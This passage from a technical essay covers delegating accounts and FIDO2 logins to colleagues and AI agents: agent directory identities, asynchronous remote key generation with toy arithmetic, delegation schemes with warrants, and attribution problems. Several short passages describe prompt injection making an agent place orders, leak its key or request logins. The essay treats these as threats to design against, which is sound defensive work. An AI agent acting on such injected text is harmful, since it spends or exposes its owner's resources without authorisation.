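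Linear, a tool for managing software projects, also treats agents as a kind of user, and administrators install them. According to Linear's *AI Agents*, when someone assigns a task to an agent, the agent does the work but a human colleague remains responsible for completing it. Linear keeps that colleague on the task as its assignee.

Company directories, which hold employees' accounts, have begun to include agents. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the documentation for a preview product, describes three levels. A blueprint is the template for a type of agent, an instance is one deployment of it, and an instance can have a user account with its own mailbox and a place in the organisational chart. This account can't have a password or a passkey and can log in only with a token issued to its instance. The agent therefore doesn't need a FIDO2 login, so nobody has to fake a human gesture for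 it.

Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor, who is responsible for the agent's purpose, decides whether the company still needs it, and can disable it. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, and a sponsor can be a group whose members all have the same rights. The sponsor doesn't have to be the person who gave the agent its task. If Carla sponsors the purchasing agent and her colleague Ana tells it to restock the printer room, the directory entry lists Carla. A record of who initiated each event, like GitHub's, is better evidence of who requested a particular order.

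An agent on a person's computer can have such an account too. Microsoft's *Entrabot Identity Research* presents an open-source program that gives a local agent its own directory identity and mailbox. The agent sends messages from its own account and logs its actions under its own identifier. This avoids the problem NIST described, in which an agent on Ana's laptop runs as Ana.

Even when an agent has a separate identity, outsiders may not see it. In Exchange, an administrator can approve a program to send mail as any user in the organisation, without a delegate permission on each mailbox. An agent connected this way could order toner in a message that appears to come from Ana.

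### Scale, limits and responsibility

Each service has to build its own delegate accounts, and Ben needs an account at every one. Bucci and colleagues trace this problem to early computer networks, where Bob needed an account on Alice's machine before she could give him access to a file. Organisations responded by agreeing to accept each other's logins, but this only helps where such an agreement exists.

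Automation may help inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SCIM as a possible way to manage agent identities. SCIM is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. However, the project planned in the paper excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and a shop would usually have to treat a customer's agent as one of these.

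Coarse permissions are a bigger problem with agents than with assistants. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky investment. Its owner could require it to ask before each new step, but people tire of such requests and start approving them without reading. A service can set more specific limits than the cloud key store that Kurnikov and colleagues built, which received only a hash. The supplier can recognize an order and enforce a limit of 500 euros, but Ana can only choose among the limits the supplier offers.

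The objection most specific to AI is that some agents exist for only seconds. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), a working-group draft from November, concludes that giving each such agent an account doesn't scale. In Microsoft's product, for example, setting up a mailbox for an agent's account typically takes 10 to 15 minutes and can take 24 hours, and the account needs a licence. Microsoft expects organisations to have thousands of agents, perhaps millions.

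The usual reply is that an account can represent more than a single run of an agent. It can represent a product, as Copilot's does, or one deployment, such as the purchasing agent at Ana's company, with a session identifier in the log to separate the runs. This seems to work well for attribution but less well for control, because all runs share the account's permissions. A run that only has to compare toner prices can also place orders, and disabling the account because one run goes wrong stops all the others.

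A company can reduce this problem by creating several identities from one blueprint, each with its own access rights, such as one for comparing prices and one for ordering. The company then has more accounts to manage, and Microsoft warns that dormant agents can keep their access long after anyone needs them.

Even a perfectly managed account doesn't make the agent answerable for what it does. The Decentralized Identity Foundation draft requires responsibility to lead back to whoever gave the agent its task. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to a car's chassis number, which is of little use to someone who has just been rear-ended. The identifier is still useful for stopping that agent, but whoever is behind it can start another.

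Ben could also let his own agent use his login, and the supplier would then record the agent's actions as Ben's. Forbidding him to pass on his permission wouldn't reliably prevent this. Bucci and colleagues argue that such bans make matters worse, because delegates get around them by sharing credentials or relaying requests, and the log no longer shows who acted.

### The 480-euro order with a delegate account

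Suppose the supplier has built delegate accounts and added agent fields like GitHub's. Ana has given Ben and her company's purchasing agent an entry each, with a limit of 500 euros per order. The log now contains one of these two records, depending on who orders the toner.

| Field | If Ben orders | If the agent orders |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:40 | 9:40 |
| Account charged | Ana | Ana |
| Acting account | Ben | Purchasing agent at Ana's company |
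| Actor is an agent | No | Yes |
| Session | Ben's passkey login at 9:36 | Agent session 4127 |
| Task started by | Ben | Ana |
| Permission used | Orders up to 500 euros, granted by Ana | Orders up to 500 euros, granted by Ana |
| Order | Toner, 480 euros | Toner, 480 euros |

The supplier can tell the two cases apart and would have refused an order for 4,800 euros. Ana doesn't have to be logged in for either delegate to act, and she can remove one without affecting the other.

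The record is weaker as proof, because Ben's permission and the link between him and his key are still only entries in the supplier's database. If Ana denies inviting Ben, the supplier has no signature from her on the invitation or the 500-euro limit. Even if the supplier had asked for her passkey when she sent the invitation, her signature would not have covered the limit, because the signed data has no field for it.

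The supplier can't observe who started the agent's task, so here too it relies on another party, the company that runs the agent, to provide Ana's name in that field. The record would look the same if Ana had asked only for a price comparison and a prompt injection had caused the order.

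## Asynchronous remote key generation: making a key for someone else

With delegate accounts, Ben has to register his own passkey at every service where he acts for Ana. Asynchronous remote key generation (ARKG) could spare him this. It lets one party make a public key for another, and only the other party can compute the matching private key. It is called "asynchronous" because the second party can be offline when the public key is made. Cryptographers have used ARKG to build schemes for delegating FIDO2 logins, but it was originally designed to deal with lost security keys.

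### A backup key in a drawer

People usually guard against losing a security key by registering two of them at every service. If Ana keeps the second one somewhere safe, such as a drawer or a bank deposit box, she has to fetch it whenever she opens an account, and she might lose it each time. Yubico, which makes security keys, saw problems with the alternatives. Copying one private key to both devices causes trouble with attestation and signature counters. Making a large stock of key pairs in advance takes more storage than a small device has, and a backup held by another company makes Ana dependent on that company.

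In 2019 Emil Lundberg and Dain Nilsson of Yubico proposed an extension to WebAuthn, inspired by a method for creating privacy-preserving Bitcoin addresses. Nick Frymann, Daniel Gardham and Mark Manulis of the Surrey Centre for Cyber Security then worked with the company to prove the cryptography secure. They also generalised it and gave it the name ARKG, and they presented the result in November 2020. The proposal works like this:

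1. Ana pairs her two security keys once. The backup key passes a public key to the everyday key and goes into the drawer.
2. When she registers at the office supplier, the everyday key creates its own passkey as usual. It also creates a public key for the backup. The supplier stores both, together with a short piece of data called a key handle.
3. If Ana loses the everyday key, the supplier sends the handle to the backup key, which uses it to compute the matching private key.
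4. The backup key creates a fresh key pair and signs the new public key with the private key it has just computed. The supplier checks the signature, accepts the new key and revokes the lost one.

The backup key can cover any number of accounts because the services store the handles. But Ana has to repeat the last two steps at each service, and each service must support the extension. ARKG was still not part of FIDO2 when Brendel, Clermont and Fischlin (2024) analysed it in *Post-Quantum Asynchronous Remote Key Generation for FIDO2 Account Recovery*.

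### The algorithm

The sender is the party that makes the public key, and the receiver is the party it is for. In Ana's case, the everyday key is the sender and the backup key is the receiver.

The original version relies on discrete logarithms. It uses a number *g* whose powers, modulo a large prime, repeat every *q* steps, where *q* is also prime. Anyone can compute *g^s* from *s*, but if *q* is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *g^s* with an ordinary computer. The algorithm also needs a key derivation function, KDF, which turns its input into a random-looking number.

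The receiver picks a secret *s* and gives the sender *S = g^s*. This happens only once. For each new service, the sender picks a fresh random number *e* and computes

$$E = g^e, \qquad k = \mathrm{KDF}(S^e), \qquad P = g^k \cdot S$$

The sender registers *P* as the public key and leaves *E* with the service as the handle. When the receiver needs the private key *p*, it takes *E* and computes

$$k = \mathrm{KDF}(E^s), \qquad p = k + s \bmod q$$

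Both sides arrive at the same *k* because *S^e* and *E^s* are both equal to *g^(es)*. This is the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret. The private key fits the public key because

$$g^{p} = g^{k+s} = g^k \cdot g^s = g^k \cdot S = P$$

The sender knows *k* but not *s*, so it cannot compute the sum.

Real systems use elliptic curves, where the public key is *P = kG + S* in the notation used earlier for ECDSA. The receiver can sign with the matching private key as with any other ECDSA key. A service verifies the signature in the usual way, and the signature doesn't reveal that someone else made the public key.

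A toy example modulo 23, with *g* = 2, shows the arithmetic. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so *q* = 11. The receiver's secret is *s* = 7, the sender picks *e* = 3, and KDF(12) is assumed to be 6.

| Party | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | *S* = 2^7 mod 23 | 13 |
| Sender | *E* = 2^3 mod 23 | 8 |
| Sender | Shared value: 13^3 mod 23 | 12 |
| Sender | *k* = KDF(12) | 6 |
| Sender | *P* = 2^6 · 13 mod 23 | 4 |
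| Receiver | Shared value: 8^7 mod 23 | 12 |
| Receiver | *k* = KDF(12) | 6 |
| Receiver | *p* = 6 + 7 mod 11 | 2 |

The keys match, since 2^2 = 4. If the sender picks *e* = 5 for a second service, *E* is 9 and the shared value is 4. If KDF(4) = 1, the new public key is 2 · 13 mod 23 = 3, and its private key is 1 + 7 = 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find *s* by trying all 11 possibilities, but the curve most common in FIDO2 has about 2^256 possibilities.

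### The authentication code

The handle also contains a message authentication code, a short checksum that depends on a secret key. In Yubico's proposal, the sender derives both this key and *k* from the shared value, then computes the code over *E*, *P* and the service's web address. The receiver recomputes the code and stops if it does not match.

Lundberg and Bradley (2026) explain in *The Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG) algorithm* that the code's purpose is mainly practical. A service doesn't know which of Ana's authenticators she has plugged in, so it may send handles for several. The code lets an authenticator that receives the wrong handle report an error straight away. Without it, the authenticator would compute a useless private key and produce an invalid signature, and nobody could easily tell why.

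The code does not authenticate the sender. Anyone who knows *S* can pick an *e*, compute the shared value and produce a valid code, so Brendel and colleagues describe it as working like a checksum. This matters when the sender and the receiver are different people. If Ben receives a handle with a valid code, he can tell someone made the key for him, but not that it was Ana.

### Security properties and assumptions

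The first security property is that nobody, including the sender, can compute a derived private key without *s*. The 2020 analysis defined four versions, which differ in what the attacker may do. In the "honest" versions, the attacker has to find the private key for a public key that a sender made. In the "malicious" versions, the attacker may invent a public key and a handle, and succeeds if it knows the private key that the receiver would compute from them. Each kind has a "weak" version and a "strong" one, and in the strong one the attacker also sees other derived private keys.

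*Access Recovery and Attestation Using Strong Authenticators* (Nartz, 2026) summarises what each proof assumes. The proof of the honest-strong version assumes only that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The malicious-strong version, which implies the other three, needs an assumption called PRF-ODH. Roughly, this means that *k* looks random to someone who knows *S* and *E* but neither secret exponent, even with some limited extra help. The proof also treats the KDF as a perfectly random function, a common idealisation called the random oracle model.

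The second property, unlinkability, means that derived public keys look like freshly generated ones, even to someone who knows *S*. The proof relies on a weaker form of PRF-ODH, again in the random oracle model.

Brendel and colleagues think the 2020 definitions of both properties are too weak. An attacker can take over an account with one forged signature, without having the whole private key. The definition of unlinkability gives the attacker the derived keys but not the handles, which the services also store, so a badly designed scheme could include *S* in every handle and still meet the definition.

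Neither criticism seems to break the original scheme. Its designers had also proved that derived keys are safe to use in other public-key protocols, including signatures. On the second criticism, Manulis and Nartz (2024) note in *Distributed Asynchronous Remote Key Generation* that the original scheme also satisfies the stronger definition of unlinkability.

Unlinkability also depends on *k* staying secret. Anyone who knows *k* and *S* can check whether *P* equals *g^k · S*. The sender can therefore reveal *k* to prove that a key was made for a particular receiver. If Ben denied that a key at the supplier was his, Ana could use *k* to show that computing its private key requires his secret *s*.

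The same proof can incriminate an innocent person. Lundberg and Bradley warn that someone who knows *S* could plant keys in the receiver's name and then prove the connection. An attacker could even shop at the receiver's expense if a seller accepted a public key without asking for a signature. They therefore recommend keeping *S* confidential where possible, even though it is a public key. A registered key shows only that someone chose Ben as the receiver, while a signature made with the private key is evidence that Ben, or someone who has his secret, acted.

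### If a derived private key leaks

A derived private key is the sum of *k* and *s*, so anyone who has both the private key and *k* can subtract:

$$s = p - k \bmod q$$

In the toy example, an attacker who knows *p* = 2 and *k* = 6 can compute the receiver's long-term secret as 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. With the handle for the second service, *E* = 9, the attacker can then compute 9^7 mod 23 = 4, KDF(4) = 1 and the private key 1 + 7 = 8. One leaked key therefore exposes every key, past or future, made for this receiver, as long as the attacker can get the handles.

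A thief who steals only *p* can't do this, because *k* hides *s*. The service can't either, since it has *P* and *E* but not *k*. But the sender computed *k* and may have kept it. This hardly matters in the backup case, since both security keys belong to Ana. But if Ana and another manager, Carla, had each made keys for Ben, and Ben's key for Ana's account leaked to Ana, she could work out his secret, compute his key for Carla's account and sign there as Ben.

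The security definitions do not cover this case. In the strong versions, the attacker may see other derived private keys but, as Manulis and Nartz restate the rules, only keys that the experiment generated, and the attacker never learns *k* for those. If the rules also revealed private keys for handles the attacker had made, the attacker could subtract *k* and win immediately.

In their specification, Lundberg and Bradley write that derived private keys stay secure even if the sender carries out its whole computation in public, and that someone who knows some derived private keys cannot recover others. Each statement is true on its own, but the security fails if an attacker has both kinds of information, because someone who watched the computation and later obtained the resulting private key could find *s*. Lundberg and Bradley do advise against revealing the intermediate values unnecessarily,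 since some of them become part of the private key. The receiver is safest keeping both *s* and the derived keys inside an authenticator that never releases them.

### The IETF draft

Lundberg and Bradley, who both work at Yubico, are writing the specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Version 11 is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027 unless they replace it. It is an individual draft intended to be informational, so it is not on course to become a standard in its present form.

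The terminology can confuse readers interested in account delegation. Lundberg and Bradley call the receiver the "delegating party", because it delegates the task of making public keys, and they call the sender the "subordinate party". If Ana made a key for Ben to use on her account, Ben would be the delegating party.

The draft describes ARKG in a general form with two components:

- A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) lets the sender use the receiver's public key to create a shared secret and a ciphertext that only the receiver can open. In the discrete-logarithm version, the shared secret comes from *S^e* and the ciphertext is *E*.
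- A key-blinding scheme changes a public key and its private key in matching ways. Here the sender multiplies *S* by *g^k*, and the receiver adds *k* to *s*.

The receiver may use a separate key pair for each component or the same one for both. The draft specifies four versions on different elliptic curves. An earlier draft also included versions for Curve25519 and Curve448, but Lundberg and Bradley removed them because those curves' keys were incompatible with this kind of blinding.

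The draft lists two known implementations, both on the P-256 curve: wwWallet, a pilot project for the European Union's digital identity wallet, and a set of prototype YubiKeys with limited availability. The wallet uses ARKG for digital credentials rather than backup. It needs a new key for each credential so that organisations that check credentials can't use the keys to track people. With ARKG, ordinary software can make these public keys in bulk while the private keys stay tied to a security device. The draft still mentions backup keys, but only as a possible use.

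### Versions that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and so recover *s* from *S*. Several groups have designed versions of ARKG that should resist this, mostly based on lattice problems, which also underlie the encryption scheme Kyber and the signature scheme Dilithium.

Key blinding is difficult with lattices. According to Nartz, lattice private keys consist of random values from a bell-shaped distribution. Adding a blinding value to such a key widens the distribution by a factor of √2, so someone who saw enough derived keys could distinguish them from fresh ones. One remedy is to discard some results so that the rest have the right distribution. The Surrey group published a lattice version in 2023, but Brendel and colleagues point out that its security in the malicious case requires a component nobody yet knows how to build. Spencer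 Wilson instead developed suitable blinding schemes in a master's thesis, and the IETF draft adopts his general construction.

Brendel and colleagues avoid blinding. The sender uses a KEM to create a shared secret and a ciphertext, turns the secret into a random seed, and generates a complete signature key pair from the seed. The sender then registers the public key, leaves the ciphertext with the service, and deletes the private key. Later, the receiver uses the ciphertext to recover the seed and generates the same key pair. The scheme works with standard components such as Kyber and Dilithium.

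The drawback is that the sender briefly holds the private key. Brendel and colleagues consider this harmless for backup, since anyone who could read the everyday key's secrets could already log in with that key's own passkey. But it would weaken attribution if the receiver were another person. Ana could keep a copy of the key she made for Ben, and the supplier could not tell her signatures from his. Nartz therefore says this version needs a fully trusted delegator.

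It does handle leaks better. A leaked key exposes only one account, because each private key comes from its own seed and does not contain the receiver's long-term secret. Brendel and colleagues' security definition even lets the attacker obtain private keys for handles the attacker made, which would immediately break the discrete-logarithm version. Someone choosing between the two for delegation would have to decide whether it is worse for a sender to always be able to sign as the receiver at one service, or to be able to do so everywhere but only after a leak.

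### Keys for a group

In all these versions, the receiver's long-term secret is a single point of failure. Anyone who steals it can compute every derived key, and if the receiver loses it, nobody can compute them. Manulis and Nartz address this with a distributed version, in which the sender makes a public key for a group of *n* receivers and any *t* of them can jointly compute the private key. For example, Ana could appoint three colleagues and require two of them to cooperate to compute the key if she is ill or has died.

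The receivers do not have to communicate beforehand. Each sends Ana a public contribution that contains encrypted material for the others. She can verify that the material is encrypted correctly without being able to read it, which stops one member from sabotaging the group with false data that would be discovered only years later. She then combines the contributions into a group key, derives a public key from it and adds the threshold *t*.

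Manulis and Nartz tested the most demanding part on a laptop. With settings that favoured speed over message size, preparing a contribution took about 1.1 seconds in a group of four and 2.8 seconds in a group of eight. Reconstructing the group's secret took about three seconds for both group sizes. With settings that produced smaller messages, reconstruction took more than 40 seconds. The security proof covers only the honest-weak version of private-key security and assumes that the sender follows the protocol.

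The group version makes misuse by one person harder but attribution less precise. The supplier stores one public key for the whole group and can't tell from a signature which two of the three colleagues cooperated. If those two reconstruct the private key on one of their computers, whoever controls that computer can sign again alone. Manulis and Nartz mention that the members could instead use their shares directly in a threshold signature scheme to produce each signature together without assembling the key.

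## Delegating a FIDO2 login with remotely generated keys

If the sender and the receiver in ARKG are different people, the backup mechanism becomes a way to delegate a login. Ana makes a public key for Ben, the office supplier accepts it for her account, and Ben logs in with a private key that Ana can't compute.

Developers had looked for a way to delegate FIDO2 logins before ARKG existed. VanderSloot (2018), in *Propose extension*, asked W3C's working group to let users give account access to a trusted person elsewhere. While registering a passkey, Ana would create a secret and a list of restrictions, and the supplier would store the restrictions with a code computed from them and the secret. Anyone who later proved they knew the secret could register their own key on her account. The restrictions could limit how long the secret worked, how many times it could be used, and which public keys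 it worked for. Nadalin (2019) closed the proposal on the group's behalf ten weeks later, without giving a reason. The proposal's main weakness was that Ana had to send Ben a secret, which someone else might intercept, whereas with ARKG she needs only his public key.

Nick Frymann, Daniel Gardham and Mark Manulis, who had helped to develop ARKG, published two delegation schemes in *Unlinkable Delegation of WebAuthn Credentials* (2022). According to Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Paper at ESORICS 2022 in Copenhagen* (2022), the owner can control the delegation, and WebAuthn keeps its security and privacy properties.

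### Remote delegation

In remote delegation, the owner stores the delegate's credential at the service. With the ARKG steps filled in, it would work like this at the office supplier:

1. Ben gives Ana his ARKG public key *S*. His authenticator keeps the matching secret *s*.
2. Ana logs in with her passkey and asks to add a delegate. Her authenticator uses *S* to compute a new public key *P* and a handle *E*.
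3. The supplier stores *P* and *E* in Ana's account record, next to her own key, with the limits and end date she has chosen.
4. Ben opens the supplier's site and asks for Ana's account. The supplier sends him a challenge and the handle.
5. Ben's authenticator computes the private key *p* from *E* and *s*, asks him for a gesture and signs the challenge.
6. The supplier verifies the signature with *P* and opens a session that has Ben's limits, not Ana's full powers.

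The result resembles an account on which Ben has registered a second passkey of his own. Würsching and colleagues favour registering a second passkey, but concede that registering every device at every account is a burden. Remote delegation moves this work from Ben to Ana. If she has accounts with ten suppliers, Ben gives her *S* once and can be offline while she makes ten keys.

The scheme also suits small devices. Authenticators have little memory, so most of them derive all their private keys from one seed or store the keys with the services (Hanzlik, Loss and Wagner, 2022). Ben's authenticator needs to store only *s*, because each supplier stores its own handle.

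The cryptography doesn't enforce Ana's limits, so the supplier has to check each order against her 500-euro ceiling, which it stores in its database, as with delegate accounts. To withdraw Ben's access, Ana has the supplier delete *P* and *E*. If he has kept the handle, Ben can still compute *p*, but the supplier no longer accepts it. The supplier also has to end any session Ben still has open. Ana's own passkey and her other delegates are unaffected.

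The supplier can verify Ben's signature with its existing software, but it has to change the rest of the process to accept a public key whose future user is absent, send the handle at login, and record which key opened each session. Both authenticators also need to support ARKG.

### Direct delegation

In direct delegation, Ana gives the credential to Ben, who presents it to the supplier when he logs in. This is a type of proxy signature, which lets one person sign on another's behalf. Many proxy signatures use a warrant, the owner's signed statement that a delegate's key may act, and within what limits. Derler, Hanser and Slamanig explain in *Privacy-Enhancing Proxy Signatures from Non-Interactive Anonymous Credentials* that the owner signs the warrant with an ordinary digital signature.

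An ordinary warrant that contained Ben's long-term public key would let two suppliers recognise him by comparing their records. Frymann, Gardham and Manulis therefore designed proxy signatures with unlinkable warrants (PSUW), which they show how to build from any version of ARKG. The idea is to give Ben a different key for each service. In its plainest form, such a scheme needs two signatures:

$$W = \mathrm{Sign}_{a}\big(P \;\|\; \text{limits} \;\|\; \text{end date}\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{p}\big(\text{login data}\big)$$

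Here *a* is Ana's private key at the supplier, and *P* is the key she derived for Ben. She sends him the handle *E* and the warrant, which consists of *P*, the limits, the end date and her signature *W*. To log in, Ben computes *p*, signs the supplier's challenge with it and sends the signature and the warrant to the supplier. The supplier verifies the warrant with Ana's public key, then verifies the login with *P*. It also checks the end date and applies the limits.

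The supplier doesn't have to store anything about Ben beforehand. It also receives Ana's signature on the 500-euro limit, which neither remote delegation nor a delegate account provides. If she later claims that she allowed only 100 euros, the supplier can use the warrant as evidence against her claim.

Withdrawing access is harder, because the supplier may not know that the warrant exists until Ben uses it. Ana has three options:

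- She can choose an early end date and issue a new warrant whenever Ben needs one.
- She can ask the supplier to block the warrant, if it keeps a list of cancelled ones.
- She can replace her own passkey, which invalidates every warrant she has signed with it. This would also happen by accident if she replaced a lost security key.

Universität der Bundeswehr München lists being able to revoke a delegation later among the aims of the project behind this work. Revocation is a general difficulty with proxy signatures. In *Anonymous, Timed and Revocable Proxy Signatures*, Almashaqbeh and Nitulescu write that applications usually need time limits, anonymity, revocation and enforceable policies, and that no earlier scheme offered all four.

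Signing the warrant also poses a practical problem, because Ana can use her passkey to sign only challenges from the supplier's own site. Either the authenticator needs an extension for signing warrants, or a page on the supplier's site has to submit the warrant's hash as the challenge. The second method requires the supplier's help, and avoiding the need for that help is much of the appeal of direct delegation.

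### What the limits can cover

Other proxy signatures allow much more specific limits. Derler and colleagues describe a scheme in which the owner signs a template with fixed and exchangeable parts. Ana could fix the product as toner and let Ben choose a quantity of one, two or three boxes. He couldn't turn the template into an order for a laptop. A FIDO2 login can't limit orders this way because Ben signs a random challenge, not an order, so the supplier has to apply the limits during the session.

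Warrants can also reveal too much. In an example from Derler and colleagues, a delegate negotiates a contract, and an ordinary warrant would show the other side the whole range of acceptable prices. The supplier can similarly learn from Ana's warrant that she is prepared to spend 500 euros. Warrant-hiding signatures avoid this by proving that the delegate's choice is within the permitted set without revealing the other choices. In a dispute, the hidden warrant can still be opened for a judge.

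These signatures always reveal the delegate's public key but can conceal the owner's limits. With PSUW, by contrast, services cannot tell that the delegate's keys belong to one person, but the supplier must read the limits to enforce them.

### The cost in milliseconds

Frymann, Gardham and Manulis specified a concrete version of their proxy signature and analysed its performance. Delegation added a few milliseconds to signing and verification, too little for anyone logging in to notice. That figure covers only the cryptography, not the time taken to send the extra data or check the limits.

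Nartz gives timings of the same order for ARKG with BLS, a signature scheme that uses different mathematics from ECDSA. In a C program, generating a public key took about 3.6 milliseconds on average, and computing the private key took about 1.1 milliseconds. The main obstacle is persuading services and authenticator makers to change their products.

### Forging a delegate and inventing one

Ana can't forge Ben's login signature, because computing *p* requires his secret *s*. There are two exceptions. In the quantum-resistant version by Brendel and colleagues, she could forge it if she kept a copy of his private key. In the discrete-logarithm version, she could forge it if *p* leaks and she has kept *k*, the value she used to derive his key.

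However, Ana could generate an ordinary key pair, register the public key as Ben's and place an order herself with the private key. The supplier wouldn't notice, because unlinkability makes a key derived for Ben look exactly like an ordinary one. A login with a delegate's key therefore doesn't prove that anyone other than Ana acted.

This is the conflict between unlinkability and attribution. The supplier can tell Ben's key from Ana's and assign every session to one of the two keys, but neither scheme gives it Ben's name. Ana could type a name when she registers the key or put one in the warrant, but the supplier would have to take her word for it.

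The supplier could ask Ben to prove his identity when he first logs in. If every supplier did this, they could link his accounts by name, and the cryptographic unlinkability would protect very little. Nartz also cautions that unlinkability doesn't extend to other metadata. Even if the suppliers don't know Ben's name, his network address might connect his logins at two of them.

A reasonable compromise would keep Ben anonymous in daily use but identify him in a dispute. This requires evidence of whom the key was made for.

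### Proving later for whom a key was made

Ana can provide this proof by revealing *k*, which lets anyone who knows Ben's public key *S* check that *P* equals *g^k · S*. Lundberg and Bradley treat this kind of proof mainly as a danger to the receiver. Using it to settle a dispute over a delegated login is an inference from the formulas, not an established procedure.

In the earlier toy example, modulo 23 and with *g* = 2, Ben's public key is 13, the derived key is 4 and *k* is 6. The equation holds because 2^6 leaves a remainder of 18, and 18 · 13 leaves a remainder of 4. If a colleague's public key is 9, 18 · 9 leaves a remainder of 1 rather than 4, so the same *k* doesn't connect the derived key to her.

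These numbers are so small that Ana could search for another *k* that incriminates the colleague, but with real keys that search is infeasible on an ordinary computer. She could make a key for the colleague from the start, but then she couldn't log in with it herself.

The proof also helps to clear Ana of placing the order, because she can't compute the private key without Ben's secret. If *P* matches Ben and a valid login signature exists, the signer was Ben or someone who had obtained his secret or this private key. If Ana invented the delegate, she can't produce a *k* that connects the key to him. A supplier would be wise to treat the owner as responsible unless she provides the proof.

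The evidence has three practical limitations:

- Someone has to establish that *S* belongs to Ben, for example with a statement he signed when he gave it to Ana.
- Ana's authenticator has to keep *k*, or the random number behind it, and be able to release it. A device designed only for logins has no reason to do so.
- Revealing *k* to someone who knows *P* also reveals *S*. If *p* ever leaks, that person can compute Ben's long-term secret as well.

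Ana could avoid publishing *k* by using it as a private key to sign the statement "I made this key for Ben". A judge who knew *S* could verify the signature with the matching public key, *g^k*, which is *P* divided by *S*. Whether Ana published *k* or signed with it, Ben's keys at other services would stay unlinkable, because each has a different *k*.

### An AI agent as the delegate

There is no known deployment of either scheme for AI agents. Mathematically, both would work as well for an agent as for Ben, since the receiver only has to keep a secret and produce signatures, but difficulties arise from who or what the receiver is.

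#### Where the key is kept

If the agent can read its own key, a prompt injection could make it publish the key. Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, managed by a separate program that the agent can't control. The program signs only for processes it has started and uses a different key for each combination of agent and service. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and his design doesn't use ARKG, but the same arrangement could protect *s*.

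The hardware prevents theft but not misuse, because injected text can still make the agent request a login at a service where it has permission. The supplier also can't tell from Ana's registration whether the agent has such hardware, because her authenticator makes only the public key. The agent's hardware has to supply any attestation later, for example at the first login.

#### The presence flag

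If nobody is there to make a gesture when an agent logs in, the login either lacks the user presence flag or carries a false one. A service that follows W3C's procedure refuses a login without the flag. Ana's gesture when she added the agent isn't a substitute, because it shows only that she was present then.

Separate delegate keys could let an agent log in without falsely signalling that a person is present. Ana could declare when she registers *P*, or in the warrant, that it belongs to an agent, and the supplier could accept logins with that key without the presence flag, as an exception to the WebAuthn procedure. Ganesan goes further and replaces both flags with ones designed for agents.

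#### What the key identifies

The key identifies whoever controls *s*, and there are several candidates.

| Who controls *s* | What a login identifies | What a thief gains by stealing *s* |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's maker, with one secret for all customers | The maker's service | Access to every account delegated to the agent |
| Ana's company, with one secret per deployment | The company's purchasing agent | Access to the accounts where this agent acts |
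| A single run of the agent | That run | Access to the accounts delegated to that run |

None of these identifies the AI model. Ana's company could replace the model behind its purchasing agent without changing the key, and the supplier wouldn't know. The supplier also couldn't reliably recognise the agent by its behaviour, because the same prompt can lead an agent to take different actions each time (*AI Identity*, 2026).

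One secret per deployment seems the most practical choice. A secret shared by all of a maker's customers is too valuable to a thief. A new secret for each run gives the most precise attribution, but Ana can't make the run's keys until it starts, which defeats the purpose of an asynchronous method. Those keys also become useless at the suppliers when the run ends.

ARKG also doesn't establish whose public key *S* is. Ana can get Ben's key from him in person, but an agent may have started a second ago. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026) describes agents as short-lived and numerous, and notes that no standard explains how to give a new one an identity from scratch. Someone, presumably the operator, has to vouch for *S* first.

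Unlinkability can protect the people an agent works for, even though the agent may have no privacy of its own. If two suppliers recognised the same purchasing agent, they could compare what Ana's company bought from each. *AI Identity* describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner so that an auditor can trace responsibility. A company would have to decide which suppliers should be able to connect the agent to its owner.

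#### Sub-agents

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to find the cheapest toner and place the order. With remote delegation, the supplier has no key for the sub-agent. If the purchasing agent shares its open session or signs the login on the sub-agent's behalf, the supplier attributes everything to the purchasing agent. For the supplier to tell the two apart, the sub-agent needs its own key on Ana's account. Either Ana has to add that key, or the purchasing agent needs permission to add delegates, which is dangerous to give to software that reads untrusted text.

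Direct delegation is easier to extend. The purchasing agent could sign a further warrant for the sub-agent, which would present both to the supplier. The supplier would have to verify every warrant and check that none granted more authority than the one before it. *Algorithms and Approaches of Proxy Signature*, a survey, describes a formal model of such chains for other proxy signatures. In this model, by Malkin, Obana and Yung, each delegate can appoint the next with a separate warrant. PSUW extends unlinkability from an account owner to a proxy. Adding further steps would require a new analysis of its security and privacy.

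### The 480-euro order with remotely generated keys

Ana has made one key for Ben and another for her company's purchasing agent, each with a limit of 500 euros per order. Either Ben or the agent logs in at 9:36 and orders toner for 480 euros at 9:40. The table applies the five questions to both schemes.

| Question | Remote delegation | Direct delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account was used? | Ana's | Ana's |
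| Who acted? | The holder of a particular delegate key | The holder of the key in a particular warrant |
| Who set the limit? | Ana, according to the supplier's database | Ana, according to her signature |
| What can an outsider verify? | The login signature | The login signature and the warrant |
| How can Ana cut off this delegate? | By deleting its key at the supplier | By letting the warrant expire or having the supplier block it |

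The supplier can tell the two cases apart because Ben and the agent have different keys, but it doesn't know whose key is whose unless Ana has told it. Under either scheme, it would refuse an order for 4,800 euros if it enforces the limits. The order is still recorded only in the supplier's log, because the delegate signed a login challenge and not the purchase.

If Ana denies having authorized anyone, the supplier has much better evidence under direct delegation, because it can produce her signature on the warrant. Under remote delegation, it can show only its own record that she added a key. If Ben denies that the key is his, Ana can reveal *k* under either scheme, as long as she has kept it and can prove that *S* is his.

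For the agent, the same proof points to the company that controls the agent's secret. It could show that the purchasing agent's key opened the session at 9:36, but not whether the order resulted from Ana's instruction or from a sentence hidden in a product description.

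## OAuth tokens that name both the owner and the delegate

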